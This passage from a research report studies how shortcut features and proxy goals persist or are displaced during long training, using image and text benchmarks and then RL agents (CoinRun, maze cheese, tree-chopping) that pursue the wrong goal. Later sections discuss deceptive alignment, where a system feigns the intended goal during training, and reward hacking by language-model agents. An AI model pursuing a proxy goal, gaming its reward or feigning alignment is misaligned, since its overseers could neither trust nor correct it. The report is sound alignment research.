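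Their model of this replaces the network's hidden features with freely trainable vectors, one per example, and uses a squared-error loss. Each distinction between classes then corresponds to a singular value σ of the label matrix, and learning it takes time proportional to 1/σ. If the large classes have R times as many examples as the small ones, their singular value is √R times as large. At R = 10, the network learns to tell the large classes apart about three times as fast as the small ones. Weighting classes by one over the square root of their size makes the two learning times equal.

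The model eventually fits every label exactly, with or without weighting. It has no inputs, so it can't represent the difference between learning a feature and memorizing an example. It therefore explains the early benefit but not why test accuracy later falls.

The two-feature example with noise inputs suggests a reason for the fall. At p = 0.1, giving each counterexample nine times the weight of a majority example cancels the shortcut's gradient, so at first the model learns the core feature and not the shortcut. But the model also memorizes the counterexamples nine times as fast. Their margins grow larger than the majority's, their gradients shrink, and the majority examples start to increase the shortcut's weight. With 4,000 noise inputs, training then moves toward the same max-margin solution as before, in which the shortcut contributes about seven times as much as the core feature.

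Idrissi and colleagues tested a similar linear example with 1,200 noise inputs. Weighting the groups solved it only if they stopped training early enough. Discarding majority examples, which, unlike weighting, changes the classifier that training converges to, also solved it. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing the groups by discarding data lowers the max-margin classifier's worst-group error when the features are heavy-tailed.

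The collapse in accuracy during weighted runs is the clearest benchmark evidence that late training can make a network worse on counterexamples. But the collapse starts from a state that the weighting created, so it provides little evidence about ordinary training, where the shortcut is already strong when the late phase begins. No one measured the features during the collapse, and accuracy could also fall without the shortcut growing if the network fits a few hundred repeated images too closely.

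### Features the last layer doesn't use

Worst-group accuracy measures a network's outputs. A network can represent the bird well in its hidden features and still give the background more weight in its last layer, which turns those features into logits.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated the two. They trained a network in the ordinary way without early stopping, threw away its last layer, and froze the rest. They then fitted a new last layer by logistic regression on held-out examples with equal numbers from each group. For Waterbirds that took only about 500 images. Worst-group accuracy rose on all four datasets:

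| | Ordinary network | New last layer, held-out data | New last layer, training data | Same, but earlier layers trained without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 58.0% | 66.5% |

Average accuracy dropped by about 1 to 5 points with the held-out data, since the shortcut really is useful on most examples.

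The two right-hand columns show results for a new last layer trained on balanced training data. On every dataset except Waterbirds, this worked better if the earlier layers had never trained on the counterexamples. A likely reason is that a network that has memorized an image of a blond man gives it hidden features that lead to the right label for reasons specific to that image. The image is then a poor guide to the features the network gives new images of blond men.

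Changing the original training settings had a large effect on the network's output but little effect on its features. Across eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation on Waterbirds, the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. With a new last layer, it was always between 88.0% and 93.1%. The 24.1% came from a run with stronger weight decay, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that weight decay reduces networks' reliance on shortcuts.

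Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on birds against a plain gray background. A network trained on the standard data got 73.8% of the worst group right on ordinary images and 93.7% on gray ones. A network trained without any counterexamples got 38.4% and 94.0%. When they ran a network on the bird alone and on the background alone, the two logits added up to roughly the logit for the whole image. Waterbirds networks thus behave much like the two-feature model, in which the contributions c and s add, and on many counterexamples the core feature's contribution is too small to outweigh the shortcut's.

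Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) report in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that ordinary training produces features about as good as those from methods designed to resist shortcuts. Architecture and pretraining mattered a great deal, and good features didn't require strong regularization. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) are more skeptical. They found that retraining the last layer on medical data can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

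### Did training put those features there?

A new last layer can also succeed with features the network didn't learn in the original training. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer to a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, without first training the network on Waterbirds, and it got 88.7% on the worst group. When they trained a network on Waterbirds from scratch, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and a new last layer raised this only to 53.9%. So most of what the Waterbirds networks represent about birds came from pretraining.

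CelebA is better evidence. A network trained on it from scratch went from 39.8% to 85.0% with a new last layer, while ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%. With over 160,000 training images, the network learned to represent hair color without pretraining, but its original last layer still relied on gender.

They also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit on top, as the shortcut, and something harder below, as the core feature. When the shortcut was right on 95% or 99% of training examples, a new last layer could classify the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on the core feature alone. For comparison, they trained a new last layer on a network that had learned only from the top digits. It classified the lower half with 92.5% accuracy for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. An accuracy of 90% on an easy core feature is therefore weak evidence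 by itself that a network learned that feature in its original training. The networks trained on both halves did better on all three, so they had learned something about the core feature.

When the shortcut was always right, the vehicles were still hard to classify even with a new last layer. In this same case, Shah and colleagues found that networks ignore everything but the digit. Gradient starvation, or something like it, can therefore affect the features themselves when there are no counterexamples and the core feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut. With even 1% counterexamples, the problem was mostly in the last layer.

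Late training did not shift the output far enough toward the core feature, even though the useful features were available and the last layer is the easiest part of the network to change. Kirichenko and colleagues trained for 50 passes over the data on CelebA, 100 on Waterbirds and 500 on the images with a digit on top.

### Does margin maximization explain the success of retraining?

With the earlier layers frozen, the last layer is a linear model, so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies to it directly whenever its training data are separable. Hill and colleagues initially hypothesized that margin maximization explains why retraining works. Late in training, the hidden features of each class can contract toward a single point, an effect called neural collapse. If the majority determines where those points lie, the last layer will also rely on the shortcut. The features of held-out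 examples haven't collapsed, so the max-margin solution for them might not rely on it.

The experiments did not support this. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, the features had only partly collapsed by the end of a standard-length run. On CelebA and CivilComments, they showed no sign of collapsing even after training more than twice as long. The retrained last layer was still far from the max-margin direction after ten times the standard number of steps, consistent with the slow convergence rate in the theorem.

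Hill and colleagues then asked whether groups with larger margins in training also had higher test accuracy. The smallest margin, which gradient descent maximizes in the limit, predicted test accuracy poorly. The average margin did better, most clearly on MultiNLI, where its correlations with test accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 across the six groups. On Waterbirds, two of the four correlations were negative. This part of the evidence is limited because it comes from only three random seeds.

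The balance of the data explained the gains from retraining the last layer. The experiments varied the ratio of minority to majority examples between 0.05 and 1 in both the original training set and the held-out set used for retraining, keeping the sizes fixed. Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the original training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was worse balanced. When the ratios were the same, retraining gained essentially nothing over ordinary training.

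Memorization alone does not easily explain this last result. The network has never trained on the held-out counterexamples, so they should be informative even when they are rare. The new last layer may memorize them too. Or the network may represent the core feature imperfectly, in which case even an ideal classifier would use a shortcut that is right 95% of the time. There would then be no reason to expect longer training on the same data to remove the shortcut.

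### Large learning rates

The learning rate, like training length, affects how far a network's weights move. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied the learning rate and trained most networks to 100% training accuracy without weight decay. The datasets included Colored MNIST, handwritten digits combined with CIFAR-10 photographs, and pairs of digits in which the brighter one was the shortcut, with p between 0.025 and 0.1. Larger rates improved accuracy on test data where the shortcut was useless, up to the point where training became unstable. Networks trained at larger rates also relied more on the core feature, as measured by which pixels influenced the output. A transformer fine-tuned on CelebA followed the same pattern.

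In their explanation, the network follows the shortcut early in training and misclassifies the counterexamples. Large steps make the logits grow quickly, so the network becomes confidently wrong on them. With a margin of 2 on a majority example and −2 on a counterexample, the counterexample's loss is about 17 times as large. If both margins double, the ratio rises to about 220. The counterexamples then dominate the loss, as if they had extra weight, and the resulting large updates break up the parts of the network that use the shortcut. With small steps this effect is weaker, and the network can keep the shortcut while it memorizes the counterexamples.

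In support of this, test accuracy was strongly correlated with the peak share of the loss that came from counterexamples during training. But a larger learning rate raises both, so they could be correlated without one causing the other.

The two-feature example supports only half of the explanation, because overconfidence pushes the shortcut's weight down hard but doesn't speed up the core feature. When the shortcut is at its best value for p = 0.1 and the core feature has barely started, the core feature's contribution grows at a rate of 0.18, half of it due to the majority. If the shortcut's logit rises far above that value, the majority's part vanishes, the counterexamples' part can't exceed p, and the rate falls to 0.10. Any benefit would have to come from damage to the shortcut, as Barsbey and colleagues suggest when they compare the large updates to resetting a subnetwork. A linear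 model has no subnetworks to reset, so it can't test that idea.

Another possible explanation is that large steps prevent margins from growing, because a network that keeps overshooting can't settle into a region of very low loss. Large steps would then work like the penalties on large logits that raised worst-group accuracy in experiments by Puli and colleagues and by Pezeshki and colleagues. However, Barsbey and colleagues describe the opposite, an early growth in logits. The explanation also has a theoretical difficulty. The logistic loss flattens as margins grow, so a step that was too large early in training becomes harmless later, at least in a linear model. Large steps could still lead to smaller final margins, and comparing those margins across learning rates would be a simple test.

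Most of the runs ended at 100% training accuracy, which is about where the late phase begins. The learning rate affected which solution the network had reached by then, so the result is better evidence about early training than about margin maximization. It also may not hold on every benchmark. In the search by Idrissi and colleagues, the best setting for ordinary training used the middle of three learning rates on all four datasets.

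### Limits of the benchmarks

Pretraining is the biggest obstacle to applying these results to this question. A network that can already recognize birds doesn't have to discover the core feature after learning a shortcut, and the background may not even be easier for it to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, about as low as on the original task, so the network now relied too much on the bird. Small networks trained from scratch are closer to the theory. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) reports that on Colored MNIST, color alone determined nearly all of the network's output for the first two passes through the training data.

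The runs are also short by the standards of the theory. The text models typically train for five to seven passes over the training data. The models that LaBonte and colleagues trained on MultiNLI never fitted all of that data, so they had hardly any late phase to study.

Selecting models by worst-group accuracy hides much of how accuracy changes during training, because the published number comes from the best checkpoint in each run. It also requires group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues selected by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell by 15.6 points. The groups used for selection are also small. CelebA has 182 blond men for validation and 180 for testing, so at 50% accuracy the standard error from sampling is nearly 4 points. Waterbirds also contains some mislabeled birds. A network can fit these only by memorizing them, and one of them may well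 have the smallest margin in the training set.

Very few experiments change only the training length. The comparison by Sagawa and colleagues does, but it has only two points in time, one of them before the network had fitted the counterexamples to the shortcut. A more informative run would start from random weights, keep every setting fixed, and continue for at least a hundred times as long as the network needs to reach 100% training accuracy. Measuring the worst-group accuracy of both the network and a new last layer trained on its features, at logarithmically spaced steps, would show whether the network ever becomes as accurate as its features allow.

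## What this implies for goal misgeneralization

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding what it does instead of showing it correct labels. Such an agent can also learn a shortcut, which here is a goal that happened to coincide with the intended one during training. If the agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random, because an agent that stays capable can use its skills to do harm.

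### Moving the coin

The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a video game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right end, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

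In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Most of the coins it collected were probably just on its path.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels was enough to greatly improve behavior on the test levels, and larger shares helped more. The share of levels that contradicted the goal of running right was probably even smaller than 2%, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin anyway. If that happens in 55% of the altered levels, fewer than 1% of all training levels are counterexamples.

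A maze experiment was less encouraging. A mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner learned to go to the corner. When the researchers placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner, the mouse kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. This is probably partly because a mouse heading for the corner still ends up close to cheese two squares away, so such examples hardly contradict the proxy.

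### What each view predicts

The proxy goal corresponds to the shortcut feature and the intended goal to the core feature. Training episodes in which the two goals call for different behavior are the counterexamples, and p is their share. The late phase begins when the agent already earns nearly all the available reward. As with shortcuts, the three views make different predictions only if training contains some counterexamples:

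| View | Training longer on the same episodes | Adding a few counterexamples late |
|---|---|---|
| Late training displaces the proxy | The intended goal eventually takes over | Works, given enough time |
| The early proxy starves other goals | Little change within a realistic run | Works less well than adding them early |
| Large margins favor the proxy | No improvement if the agent can memorize the counterexamples | Depends on how many different ones there are |

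In the two-feature example, late counterexamples work about as fast as early ones. Suppose the model trains without counterexamples until the shortcut contributes 5 to the logit, and 10% of the examples then become counterexamples. The shortcut's contribution falls to about 2.3 within half a unit of time, and the core feature overtakes it roughly 10 units after the change. It also takes roughly 10 units when the counterexamples are there from the start. But a linear model can't run out of neurons to learn the core feature, so the example leaves out one reason a late correction might fail.

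If the proxy remains, longer training may do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a biased model of the reward. Improving the model of the world makes such an agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### Rare counterexamples in mazes

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It varies p from 0.00001 to 0.1 in three purpose-built grid worlds. In "Cheese in the Corner", the cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In "Cheese on a Dish", the cheese and a dish usually share a square, but only the cheese earns a reward. In "Keys and Chests", the agent needs keys to open chests, and keys are usually scarce, so it may learn to hoard them.

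With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, agents pursued the proxy until p reached about 0.1 in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 0.01 in Cheese on a Dish. They still did well on the usual levels, and on the unusual ones they were good at reaching the corner or the dish, so they were capable but had learned the wrong goal.

The researchers then trained beyond the standard 200 million steps in Cheese on a Dish. At p = 0.001, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing during the extra training, as we would expect if displacement occurs. At lower p, even 1,500 million steps weren't enough to match what the better training methods described below mostly achieved in 200 million.

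That failure at lower p is weak evidence of entrenchment, because the agent may not have seen enough counterexamples yet. Training replaced each maze after 128 steps, so a run of 200 million steps covers about 1.6 million mazes. At p = 0.001, about 1,600 of those are counterexamples, which is roughly where the agent began to recover. At p = 0.0001, even a run of 1.5 billion steps includes only about 1,200. The generator also keeps producing new mazes, so the agent has little opportunity to memorize the counterexamples, and the result is weak evidence about training on a small fixed set.

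Another of their experiments varied how prominent the proxy was. The agent's input normally shows the dish in six channels and the cheese in one. When the dish had only one channel, all methods were somewhat robust even at small p, while additional channels made ordinary training much more likely to fail. In a linear model, six identical inputs act like one input √6 times as large, which gives the shortcut about a sixfold head start. So the scale of the shortcut, B in the two-feature example, seems to matter for goals too.

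The better methods choose training levels by regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns on a level and the most it could earn. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so these methods train it on more of them, without anyone having to identify the proxy. In Cheese in the Corner, all of these methods worked at p = 0.01. The strongest version, which also edits levels and is given the highest possible reward, was robust in all three environments at every positive p tested. But it needs an accurate value for that reward. In Keys and Chests, the same level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the highest reward from the agent's own attempts.

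### Rewards instead of labels

The theorems about margins assume fixed labels, separable data and a loss that never reaches zero. How much of the theory survives without fixed labels can be worked out for the simplest possible agent, which chooses once between two actions and gets a reward of 1 for the right one. Let m be its margin in favor of the right action, so that it chooses this action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Training on expected reward multiplies the gradient by g(m)(1 − g(m)), where the logistic loss has g(m):

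| Margin | Gradient factor, logistic loss | Gradient factor, expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |

When margins are positive, the classifier and the agent behave alike, and their margins keep growing. They differ when margins are negative. A confidently wrong classifier gets a large correction because the label gives the right answer, but a confidently wrong agent gets almost none, because it hardly ever tries the right action and so never learns that this action earns more reward.

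This removes what drives the core feature to displace the shortcut. In the two-feature example with B = 10 and p = 0.1, the core feature overtakes the shortcut at about t = 10 under the logistic loss. When the objective is expected reward, the shortcut contributes about 11 to the logit at t = 1,000 and the core feature about 0.14, so the agent chooses correctly on about one counterexample in 60,000. The core feature overtakes the shortcut only after t = 10^21.

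Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result using the related fact that reward has a limit. If an agent can earn at most 1 per episode, ignoring the intended goal on a share p of episodes lowers its average reward by at most p. Some agent that always pursues the proxy is therefore within p of the best possible average reward. At p = 0.001, an agent could earn 99.9% of the maximum and still have entirely the wrong goal. They prove that such an agent exists, not that training finds it. The logistic loss has no such limit, because it keeps growing as the model becomes more confident on an example it gets wrong.

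Many training methods add an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for staying uncertain, and this changes the outcome. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use a bonus of strength τ in a simple model of how agents come to value objects. It makes the gradient proportional to

(1 − τm) g(m)(1 − g(m))

so growth stops at a margin of 1/τ. The value of τ that best fitted their agents' behavior was 0.698, which puts the limit at 1.43.

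With that τ in the two-feature example, the shortcut's contribution first settles near 1.15, and the core feature again overtakes it at about t = 10. Every example then moves toward the same margin of 1.43, which requires the shortcut's contribution to fall to zero, so the agent unlearns the proxy completely. Equal margins removed the shortcut for the same reason in the analysis by Puli and colleagues. But the result depends heavily on the bonus's strength. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used bonuses of 0.001 and 0.01 in their mazes. In the two-feature example, even 0.01 would let the shortcut's contribution grow toward 80, and the gradients would vanish long before it got there.

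Moving the coin in 2% of levels helped, so real agents evidently do better than this calculation suggests. They make many choices per episode and can reach the coin by chance while doing something else. The calculation is most relevant to tasks in which an agent with the wrong goal would almost never achieve the right one by accident.

A learned critic is another complication because, unlike the labels in supervised learning, it can pick up a shortcut during training. The critic predicts future reward, and the agent learns from the difference between the reward it gets and what the critic predicted. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. It had also learned a slightly different proxy from the agent's. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached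 the wall, although the critic valued the spot just before the wall most.

### Agents that change their own data

In a fixed dataset, p stays the same whatever the network learns. An agent's behavior affects what it experiences next, so p can rise or fall during training.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which pursuing the proxy produced counterexamples to it. An agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns continuously, without resets. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better, and both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" fit its experience. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward fell to almost zero for a long time. It then learned to leave trees alone when only a few remained, and eventually it kept six to nine standing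 in most of its environments.

Longer training displaced the proxy here through new experience, not through larger margins on old experience. The displacement also depended on the damage being reversible. When the minimum regrowth rate was set to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

Another of their agents collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were nearly always present in training episodes of 25 steps, so shields were usually useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost the same as those trained on 200-step episodes. The longer episodes included the missing counterexamples, times when shields were no longer useful, which more training on 25-step episodes might never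 have supplied.

An agent can also avoid counterexamples to its proxy goal. If one corridor leads to the proxy and another to the intended goal, an agent that always takes the same corridor may never learn what is in the other.

### Does it matter which goal came first?

AI alignment researchers have discussed a broader version of this question, which they call path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger, in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define it as "the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of the training process". If path dependence is high, early features can "kill gradients" for others, which is also called gradient starvation, and developers could shape a system's goals by intervening early. If it is low, late changes may "wipe out early circuits", and a goal that looked stable for most of training could disappear near the end. Hebbar and Hubinger say they are "mostly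 agnostic" about which is true.

In a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gave evidence for both high and low path dependence. Evidence for high path dependence is that copies of the language model BERT given the same further training sometimes generalized very differently, and that repeated runs of the same reinforcement learning setup can succeed or fail by chance. Evidence for low path dependence is that networks end up with exactly the same algorithm in grokking, and that Mingard and colleagues found gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as random sampling of networks that fit the data. Hubinger leaned "a little bit towards low path dependence".

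Readers of the post by Hebbar and Hubinger disagreed about how path-dependent training is. One would bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because results replicate so well. Another saw a sign of high path dependence in the "ossification" reported in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, a study of how pretraining affects later learning. A third expected path dependence to vary between training methods, and thought developers should treat it as something to choose. The third view seems the most plausible, because the optimizer, weight decay and dataset size each changed the outcome in the evidence on shortcuts.

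Shard theory gives a reason to expect early goals to last. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, whose theory CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes, describe human values as influences on decisions, formed through reinforcement and activated in particular contexts. For example, someone who enjoys seeing a friend smile becomes more inclined to do whatever led to the smile. If the theory also applies to artificial agents, an agent's early values would affect which actions it takes, and so which actions later rewards can reinforce. The agent that always takes the same corridor is an extreme case.

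The grokking evidence is weaker than it looks. In most of the experiments described earlier, the late switch happened in a reasonable time only with weight decay. *Same features, different encodings* compared grokking with steady learning on three tasks, and its title suggests that both produced the same features but stored them differently. The data in these tasks also determine a single correct answer, whereas the data don't determine one for an agent that has only seen coins at the right end.

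Low path dependence would not by itself rule out goal misgeneralization. If the max-margin solution uses the shortcut, every run may end with the same wrong goal. Low path dependence means only that early training has little effect on the outcome, so the argument for displacement also requires that training runs converge on the intended goal.

Hubinger's main concern is deceptive alignment, which counterexamples can't correct. In CoinRun, by contrast, "we can solve that problem by just moving the gold coin". A deceptively aligned system would understand the intended goal and pursue it during training only so that it could pursue another goal later. It would behave in training exactly like a system with the right goal, so p would be zero by construction, and the max-margin argument for displacement wouldn't apply.

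### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young directly tested whether a goal learned in one stage of training survives a later stage. Their agents moved through small mazes toward an object with a particular shape and color, such as a red cross. In the main comparison, 12 agents trained on one object, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second. Training on each object lasted 3 million steps. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it went to, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

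Features that appeared only in the first object kept much of their value after the second stage. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and the new feature less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

Their model explains the pattern. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and training stops changing an object's value once it reaches V. Training on a red diamond gives V/2 to red and V/2 to diamonds. When training switches to red crosses, a red cross is already worth V/2, so training adds only another V/2, split equally between red and crosses. Red ends at 3V/4, diamonds at V/2 and crosses at V/4. This agent would prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, even though its most recent training was on crosses.

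The model differs from margin theory because of the limit V. In a linear classifier, the weights keep growing until any early advantage is negligible. In this model, growth stops at V, so whatever the second stage doesn't change keeps its share permanently.

The order of the stages mattered much less than their content. To measure this, Brown and Young fitted several versions of the model to all 298 agents they trained, which included some that had seen distracting objects:

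| Model of the agent's preferences | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Uses both stages, in order | 0.151 |
| Uses both stages, ignores the order | 0.153 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.368 |

Earlier training clearly affected the agents, but the order of the goals mostly didn't matter. It had a strong effect only when the two objects shared a feature.

These results don't settle whether displacement happens. In the main comparison, each maze contained only one object during training, so an agent that still valued diamonds in the second stage lost no reward for doing so. In this report's terms, p was zero, and all three views would predict persistence. Brown and Young also fixed the length of the second stage and trained only one agent per sequence of objects.

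Evidence from language models is even less direct. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* finds that reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences, keep biases from the language models they were built on. It calls the effect "surprisingly durable" across different sources and amounts of preference data. This is consistent with early training having lasting effects, though a bias in scoring is not the same as a goal that an agent pursues.

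*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the role of the starting point more cleanly. It used two versions of the language model OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one after training on 5 billion more tokens (pieces of text). Both then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates. They learned different things, and the answers and rewards can't explain the difference. But random rewards favor neither a proxy nor an intended goal.

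Longer training made language models worse in several recent experiments, but the reward itself was wrong in those experiments, which is a different problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded separately for searching, citing sources, following a format and being correct. Its average score for exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from about 26.8 at step 500 to about 19.9 at step 1,000, while its training reward rose. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning did not correct agents that pursued a flawed reward in grid worlds. In cases like these, every training step rewards the model for following the proxy. Margin theories concern the opposite case, in which the feedback is right but seldom distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal.

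None of these language-model experiments follows a proxy through much longer training while keeping the reward correct and the share of counterexamples small and fixed. The maze runs of Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest for reinforcement learning agents, but they included the counterexamples from the start. No study here tests whether the same number of counterexamples would work as well if they were introduced only after the proxy was firmly established.
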